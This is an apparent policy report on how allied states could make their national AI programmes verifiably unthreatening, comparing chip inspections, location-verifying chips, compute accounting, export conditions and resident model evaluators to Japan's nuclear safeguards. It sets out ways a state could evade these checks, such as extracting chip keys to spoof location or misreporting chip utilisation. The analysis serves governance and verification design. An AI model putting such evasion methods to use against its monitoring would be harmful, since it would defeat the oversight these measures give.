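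The argument is strong for the three allies, which announce their purchases and buy largely from one American company. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, so it has some of the influence over AI hardware that it once had over Japan's reactor fuel. The consultancy IDC (2026) calls Japan's plan "A Sovereignty Built on Dependence". Suppliers of rented models can cut off access even faster, though not to models whose weights the customer has already downloaded. A guest article in the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes how British firms lost access to a frontier model overnight because of a decision in another country.

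Chip tracking is less reliable against a state that wants to evade it. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may learn to spread one large training run across many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres. Inspectors would also have to find chips sold before tracking began. Even if they located every chip, they would still have to find out what each was being used for.

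Even good chip tracking would reassure some governments more than others. The United States can learn a great deal about Japanese and South Korean chips from the company that sells them, much as it once learned about Japanese plutonium through its consent rights. China has no such access and would have to rely on satellite images, spies and whatever Japan and South Korea chose to publish.

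## Which transparency measures could make an allied state's AI programme look unthreatening?

An allied government could do most to make its AI programme look unthreatening by letting inspectors count its chips and outsiders test its models. Inspectors could start counting now, and some governments already test models before release. A yearly public account of what the chips compute would be the closest equivalent to Japan's plutonium balance, but nobody can yet check such an account well. A 1 per cent error in a large programme's account could hide a training run big enough to fall under the European Union's strictest rules for general-purpose models.

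Most of the research on these measures assumes a treaty. Baker and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, ask how rivals such as the United States and China could check that each was following agreed rules. Scher and Thiergart also assume that governments badly want the agreement to work. Japan, South Korea and Britain could use the same methods, but they would be volunteering evidence, as Japan did with its plutonium balance, and would have to decide for themselves what the evidence should show.

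| Measure | Counterpart in Japan's nuclear record | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared and inspected chips and data centres | Full-scope safeguards | Possible now; Malaysia plans a law on declarations |
| Searches for undeclared sites | Additional Protocol | Researchers do some; no international body has a right to |
| Yearly public account of compute use | Plutonium balance | Proposed; ways to check it are still in research |
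| Published limit on purposes | Three non-nuclear principles | One vague pledge by the United States and China |
| Conditions set by chip suppliers | Consent rights | In force, but aimed at China |
| Testing by resident evaluators | None close | Occasional outside testing exists; resident testing is newer |

### Counting the chips

The simplest measure is for inspectors to visit a data centre, compare the chips with the owner's declaration, and install cameras to detect any removal of chips. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately if they let inspectors in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of such methods, also rates inspection as deployable today, though it takes a lot of labour and does not provide continuous monitoring.

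Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If Japan's planned data centre declared 27,500 GPUs and 275 were missing, an inspector who checked 300 serial numbers at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. A few dozen missing chips would be harder to detect, but they would be too few to train a frontier model.

The observer would learn the number, type and location of the state's chips, but nothing about what they compute. The risk to secrets is moderate, because inspectors might see military equipment or companies' confidential network and cooling designs.

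Chips could also report their own location. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 200 km. A cheat can only delay the reply. However, anyone who extracted the key from the chip could answer from a machine near the server while the chip itself was abroad. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. The method requires no on-site visits, and the reply reveals only the chip's general location.

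Malaysia has come closest to a national declaration of chips. In November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres would have to disclose their operators, locations and GPU counts (Reuters, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). He said some firms had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026).

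The Malaysian plan is narrower than full-scope safeguards. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the plan will cover only GPUs under American export controls, and that the government expects to introduce a data centre bill in parliament in 2027. An analyst told the newspaper that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that those who only rent out space may not know who uses the chips. Because Malaysia is also responding to pressure from Washington, its law is a test of whether a government can collect the figures, but offers little evidence of whether they would reassure a neighbour.

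Allies could begin by allowing inspection of the computers they pay for. Japan's industry ministry could make inspection a condition of its next payment to FRONTia. South Korea and Britain could attach the same condition to the GPUs they buy for researchers and companies.

### Looking for sites that nobody declared

A government's declaration of its AI chips offers limited reassurance if it could have others. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that the weakest part of enforcement would be finding hidden data centres. Seven of the proposals include on-site inspectors, but only five include protection for whistleblowers. The analysis covers only technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and diplomatic obstacles, so enforcement would probably be harder in practice.

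Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, mostly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site holds roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the chips would take about a month to perform 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for regulating a model closely. A government could therefore train such a model in a building that satellites might not recognise as a data centre.

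Public records show who owns AI chips more often than where the chips are. Epoch AI identified the sites of only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large, visible facilities. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. The other 4.5 million include about 1.1 million attributed to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners.

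Electricity records can help to spot a discrepancy but cannot give a chip count, because a half-empty site with busy chips could use as much power as a full site with idle ones. Malaysia also wants data centres to report their electricity use, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that chips' real power draw varies and that the plan lacks physical audits.

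Supplier records are more promising because few companies make the parts. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the advanced packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start. Nuclear inspectors had a similar task in South Africa in the early 1990s, when they had to reconstruct years of uranium production from old operating records.

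People may notice activity that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, and three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These three are the most readily available because they need little new technology. But whistleblower programmes are less effective when few people know the secret or those who do are loyal, and interviews are less effective when staff lie well.

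The law also limits who can learn from a whistleblower. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it does not directly help foreign governments. A South Korean engineer who told Beijing about a military AI project would probably go to prison. An allied state that wanted its whistleblowers to reassure outsiders would need to let them report to an international body.

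Even a perfect search of Japan would miss computing power that a Japanese company or ministry rented abroad. This gap is smaller under the Additional Protocol, because a state that used another country's reprocessing plant would still have to ship the fuel there, and fuel is much harder to move across borders than training data.

### A plutonium balance for compute

Plutonium stays in store until someone uses it, but an hour of unused chip time is gone for good. A compute balance would therefore have no opening and closing stock. It would start from what the chips could have done in the year and subtract what the operator can account for:

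unexplained compute = capacity of the chips − idle capacity − declared work

Take a programme with 100,000 accelerators, the general name for AI chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and over the year they average 40 per cent of that. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

In an account of a year's computing on 100,000 accelerators, an error of 1 per cent is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, as much as 1,000 accelerators would do in a year of undeclared work. That is more than the 10²⁵ operations of training compute above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

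The same 1 per cent would be about ten bombs' worth of plutonium at Rokkasho. The method used there to calculate the chance of an alarm also works here. If 1 per cent is the standard deviation and inspectors accept one false alarm in twenty, the chances of an alarm are as follows.

| Size of the hidden training run | Share of the year's compute | Chance that the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% (a false alarm) |
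| 10²⁵ operations | 0.8% | 20% |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.6% | 48% |
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 3.2% | 94% |
| 10²⁶ | 7.9% | Almost certain |

Accounts this accurate would make it very hard to hide a training run ten times the size of the European threshold. They would probably miss a single run at the threshold, and would miss the much smaller job of adapting an existing model for military work.

Real accounts would be less accurate than this for some years, mainly because of idle capacity. If the operator reported 40 per cent use and the true figure was 45 per cent, the difference would be about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, or sixteen training runs at the European threshold. Nobody could detect that difference by counting chips. Errors in measuring plutonium are at least partly random, whereas an operator with something to hide would deliberately report a false utilisation figure.

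The required accuracy also rises as training methods improve. If the number of operations needed to train a given model keeps halving every eight months, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ two years later. That is 0.1 per cent of the example programme's yearly total.

More frequent accounts would help, as they should at Rokkasho, but mainly against a government in a hurry. The programme performs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations a week, so a secret run of 10²⁵ operations done in one week would take two-fifths of that week's total and be obvious. Spread evenly over a year, the same run would take less than 1 per cent of each week's total and be as hard to detect as slow theft of plutonium.

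Several research groups are working on ways to check the declared work. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors re-running a sample of it in a data centre that both sides trust, then showing that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. Baker and colleagues would add either power meters and other sensors outside the chips, to estimate the total independently, or devices that tap the data passing between chips. AI chips do not always produce the same result twice, so a re-run may not match an honest declaration. It is also hard to estimate how efficiently a given job should have run.

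*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that records traffic at a simpler place, the single point where a whole cluster of chips connects to the outside world. Inspectors would still have to work out whether the recorded traffic matched what the operator had declared.

Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial research progress, a determined state could get round the technical checks. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the mechanisms they studied needed years of development. However, they thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

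A compute balance would give the total and how the state divided it between, say, universities, companies and the armed forces. For now, an observer would have to take these figures largely on trust. The balance would also not show whether a model declared as a factory-robot model was good at guiding drones. Publishing totals puts few secrets at risk, but checking them could expose models, code and training data, so much of the research is about how to verify the totals without revealing that material. European law already requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute they used, but this documentation goes to regulators model by model and does not add up to a national balance.

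### Saying what the programme is for

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). He added that no major military operation should start without a person involved. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

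The pledge is ambiguous, like Japan's ban on bringing in nuclear weapons, which Tokyo and Washington interpreted differently for decades. "Major" has no agreed meaning, and a person might be "involved" by pressing a button after a machine has chosen the target. Satellite images would not show outsiders whether a decision was major or how a person was involved.

A narrower promise from an ally would be easier to test. FRONTia is supposed to build models for robots and factories, so the Japanese government could promise that the computers it pays for will not be used for defence work, and report any exceptions each year. South Korea could not honestly make the same promise, because its science ministry has said that the frontier project will serve national security needs. It could still publicly rule out particular uses, such as attacks on other countries' networks.

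Hardware can support some promises. Scher and Thiergart favour limits on how much data can flow in and out of a small group of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast internal connections but an external link that can handle users' questions and is too slow for a large training run. Engineers could probably add such limits with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors could check them without reading code. The limits suit data centres that only run finished models, so they would not help with FRONTia or the new Korean project, which exist to train models.

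Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing models that refuse to help break international agreements, which they think is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work. This would be a weak reassurance about a state, however, because a government that holds the weights could retrain the model.

A published limit puts almost no secrets at risk and costs little. Observers can see what the government is willing to be held to, and a later change would be a signal, as Takaichi's silence about the non-nuclear principles was. But a published limit doesn't reveal what anyone is doing in secret.

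### What the chip seller can demand

The United States tightened its conditions on AI chips on 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

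An accelerator like those in the example above scores 16,000 when working in 16-bit numbers, so 750 would reach the limit. At 40 per cent use, they would need just over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the chips between them.

The new rule resembles the old consent rights over Japan's reactor fuel. American control continues after the sale, and chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their use changes, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Suppliers must also find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre will not share its checks, the American authorities presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

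American consent rights governed what Japan did with its own plutonium, which is the kind of control that matters most to a neighbour. The data-centre rule instead governs which foreign companies an ally may serve, so it would not stop a Japanese or South Korean ministry from training a military model on its own chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as good news for data centres in allied countries that they can still buy American chips. The same rule formally cancelled an earlier American control on exports of some model weights, so it does not track the weights, which are the easiest part of the capability to copy.

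On 30 November, Nvidia added a condition of its own, saying that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Software on the customer's servers sends operating data to Nvidia, and on the two newest generations of chips it can also prove cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

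TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties. Those GPUs are about half of one per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch's count. The tool cannot show who is using a chip, because a customer in another country can rent it.

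Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers track where their advanced chips are and report suspected diversions. Companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or chips that signal their location, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The semiconductor industry's association had called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, though they never put this in writing.

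The act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in November (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, The Korea Times, 2026), and lawmakers were still trying to get it into the final version in early December (*Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, The Standard). It would locate diverted chips but not switch them off. Foster says he will propose next year that advanced chips need a licence to run, which each chip would have to verify before connecting.

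Licences built into AI chips would give Washington a stronger hold over allies than it ever had over Japan's plutonium, because it could refuse to renew them without having to recover any hardware. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. Washington rarely refused Japan outright when it had the power to, so a worried observer would have to ask whether it would refuse an ally now.

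Under these conditions the ally's commercial secrets end up with a foreign company and a foreign government, while Beijing learns nothing.

### Evaluators inside the company

The danger a country poses to others depends more on what its models can do than on how many chips it has, and only testing measures those abilities directly. Resident evaluators, working in the developer's offices, would test models during training and before release for abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They would also see which projects the company was starting.

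An AI evaluator would be examining the equivalent of the weapon itself. Japan's nuclear record has no close parallel, because IAEA inspectors do not examine warhead design.

Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties with testing AI models. Evaluators must be sure they have the real model and not a weaker copy. Neither side should be able to steal from the other during the test. And the tests must measure what they are supposed to, which they often don't because the science is young.

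Chips with a secure area, called a trusted execution environment, can help with the first two. Both sides approve the test program in advance. The chip loads the model and the program into the secure area, runs them, and releases only the score. The developer keeps its weights secret, and the evaluator can keep its questions secret so the developer cannot train the model to pass. The chip can also confirm that the weights it tested match those in public use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

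Testing would leave two large gaps. A developer could show evaluators one model and keep another elsewhere, unless the evaluators could also see what its chips were doing. A government could adapt a model after the test, for example with military data. Test results that show weak capabilities are less reassuring than they look, because someone else might get more out of the model than the evaluators did. Results that show strong capabilities would be more reliable, but would probably alarm neighbouring states.

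This measure puts the most valuable secrets at risk. Resident staff would learn training methods that a company may have spent billions to develop, and a report listing a model's hacking abilities would be useful to hackers. The highest level in one scheme for auditing AI companies combines short-notice inspections, hardware checks and continuous monitoring for deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the scheme's designers as saying this level is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

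Less demanding transparency measures already exist. Since 2024, Britain's government-run AI Security Institute has tested some companies' models before release, with their agreement, and Japan and South Korea have institutes of their own. Washington and Beijing are at an earlier stage. Bessent said in November that they would discuss sharing ways of testing advanced systems and warning each other of safety problems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Days before the Shenzhen summit, the emergency channel they had discussed in September was still not working.

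If rivals agreed on tests, Seoul could run the Chinese tests on its own model and publish the scores. Chinese officials would know what the tests measured, even if they doubted that South Korea had run them on its best model.

### Targets, accusations and partial inspectors

One objection is that a declared site is easier to attack. Iran's declared enrichment plants were bombed while inspectors were still working in the country. But declaring a large data centre reveals little. The Japanese site will have 140 megawatts of capacity, fourteen times the size that satellites reliably detect, and its builders have announced it to the press. Declaring a small or military site reveals more. A government could publish national totals and give addresses only to inspectors, or use chips that report only a general location, though neither measure would protect these sites from an attacker with good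 spies.

Critics also object that published figures can be used to support accusations. China based part of its 2026 case against Japan on Japan's own plutonium report. A compute balance would be easier to use this way, because the totals are likely to rise every year, and no government that is paying for AI can sensibly promise to own fewer chips. Britain plans a twentyfold increase by 2030, and a hostile reader could quote that figure without context.

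Secrecy wouldn't prevent such accusations, since outsiders already estimate chip numbers from sales records and satellite pictures, and would probably assume the worst about the rest. A better defence is to publish what the chips are used for alongside the totals, and to invite rivals to do the same. If they refuse, as China has with its recent plutonium figures, their complaint is weaker. But there is no agreement on how much compute is enough, so a government could publish honest accounts for decades and still be unable to answer the charge that it has too much.

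The hardest objection to answer is that an ally's inspector may not convince a rival. American officials can check Japanese data centres through Nvidia, and British evaluators could test South Korean models, but Chinese officials have no reason to believe either. Japan, South Korea and Britain joined an American-led declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026, and a Chinese spokeswoman said in response that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. Chinese officials would probably see inspection by members of that group as another benefit of membership.

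Some measures reduce the need to trust the inspector. Both sides could take apart a sample of the monitoring devices before installation, and could publish the software that analyses the data. Baker and colleagues think network taps and sensors are better suited to this than security features inside AI chips, because a rival would suspect the chip's manufacturer. Mutual inspection would go further. Argentina and Brazil check each other's nuclear plants, and Japan and South Korea could do the same with state-funded data centres, though each may worry more about other countries.

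Inspectors from an allied state are more credible if they sometimes publish unfavourable findings. If British evaluators had a record of publicly criticising British and American models, their favourable findings about a Korean model would be more convincing, even in Beijing.

### Which measures answer which question

An observer wants to know what exists, whether anyone has diverted it, and how much warning there would be if the state changed its intentions. For AI, diversion means using chips or models for something other than their declared purpose. The ranking below is an inference from the evidence on each measure, and no study named here ranks them this way. It gives most weight to what a government could do within about two years, and takes the viewpoint of a friendly but worried government, such as the US government.

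| Rank | Measure | What exists? | Has anyone diverted it? | How much warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declared and inspected chips | Good for chips, nothing on models | Little | Some, if the state expels inspectors or starts a new site |
| 2 | Resident evaluators | Good for the models they see | Some, if they also see the list of projects | Some, from new projects |
| 3 | Conditions set by suppliers | Good for American chips | Some, on who rents them | Some, from new orders |
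| 4 | Searches for undeclared sites | Large sites only | Little | Some, from construction |
| 5 | Yearly account of compute use | Fair | Little until others can check it | Little, since it comes after the year ends |
| 6 | Published limit on purposes | Nothing | Nothing | Some, if the government changes it openly |

Counting chips comes first because it can be done now and the other checks rely on it. Without a count, nobody can audit compute, and evaluators cannot be sure they have seen every model because they don't know how many machines could have trained one. Resident evaluators come second because only they would measure what a model can do, though this ranking depends on a developer agreeing to let them in and on better tests.

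The yearly account ranks low because the tools for checking it are still inadequate in 2026. If researchers solved that problem, it would rise to second or third, since it is the only measure designed to find diversion inside a declared site.

Beijing would rank these measures differently. It would put searches first, because China can use its own satellites and spies, and supplier conditions last, because the information goes to Washington. Resident evaluators chosen by Seoul or Tokyo would be worth much less to it. An ally that wants to reassure both capitals would therefore do best to start with inspected chip counts and invite inspectors whom neither capital controls.

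None of the six measures can detect with any confidence that someone has copied a model's weights. Scher and Thiergart's best suggestion is to secure the data centre so strongly that the weights cannot leave, and to watch it closely. That could protect the weights from thieves and foreign spies, but it does much less to reassure a neighbour about the government, which could order the operator to hand over a copy.
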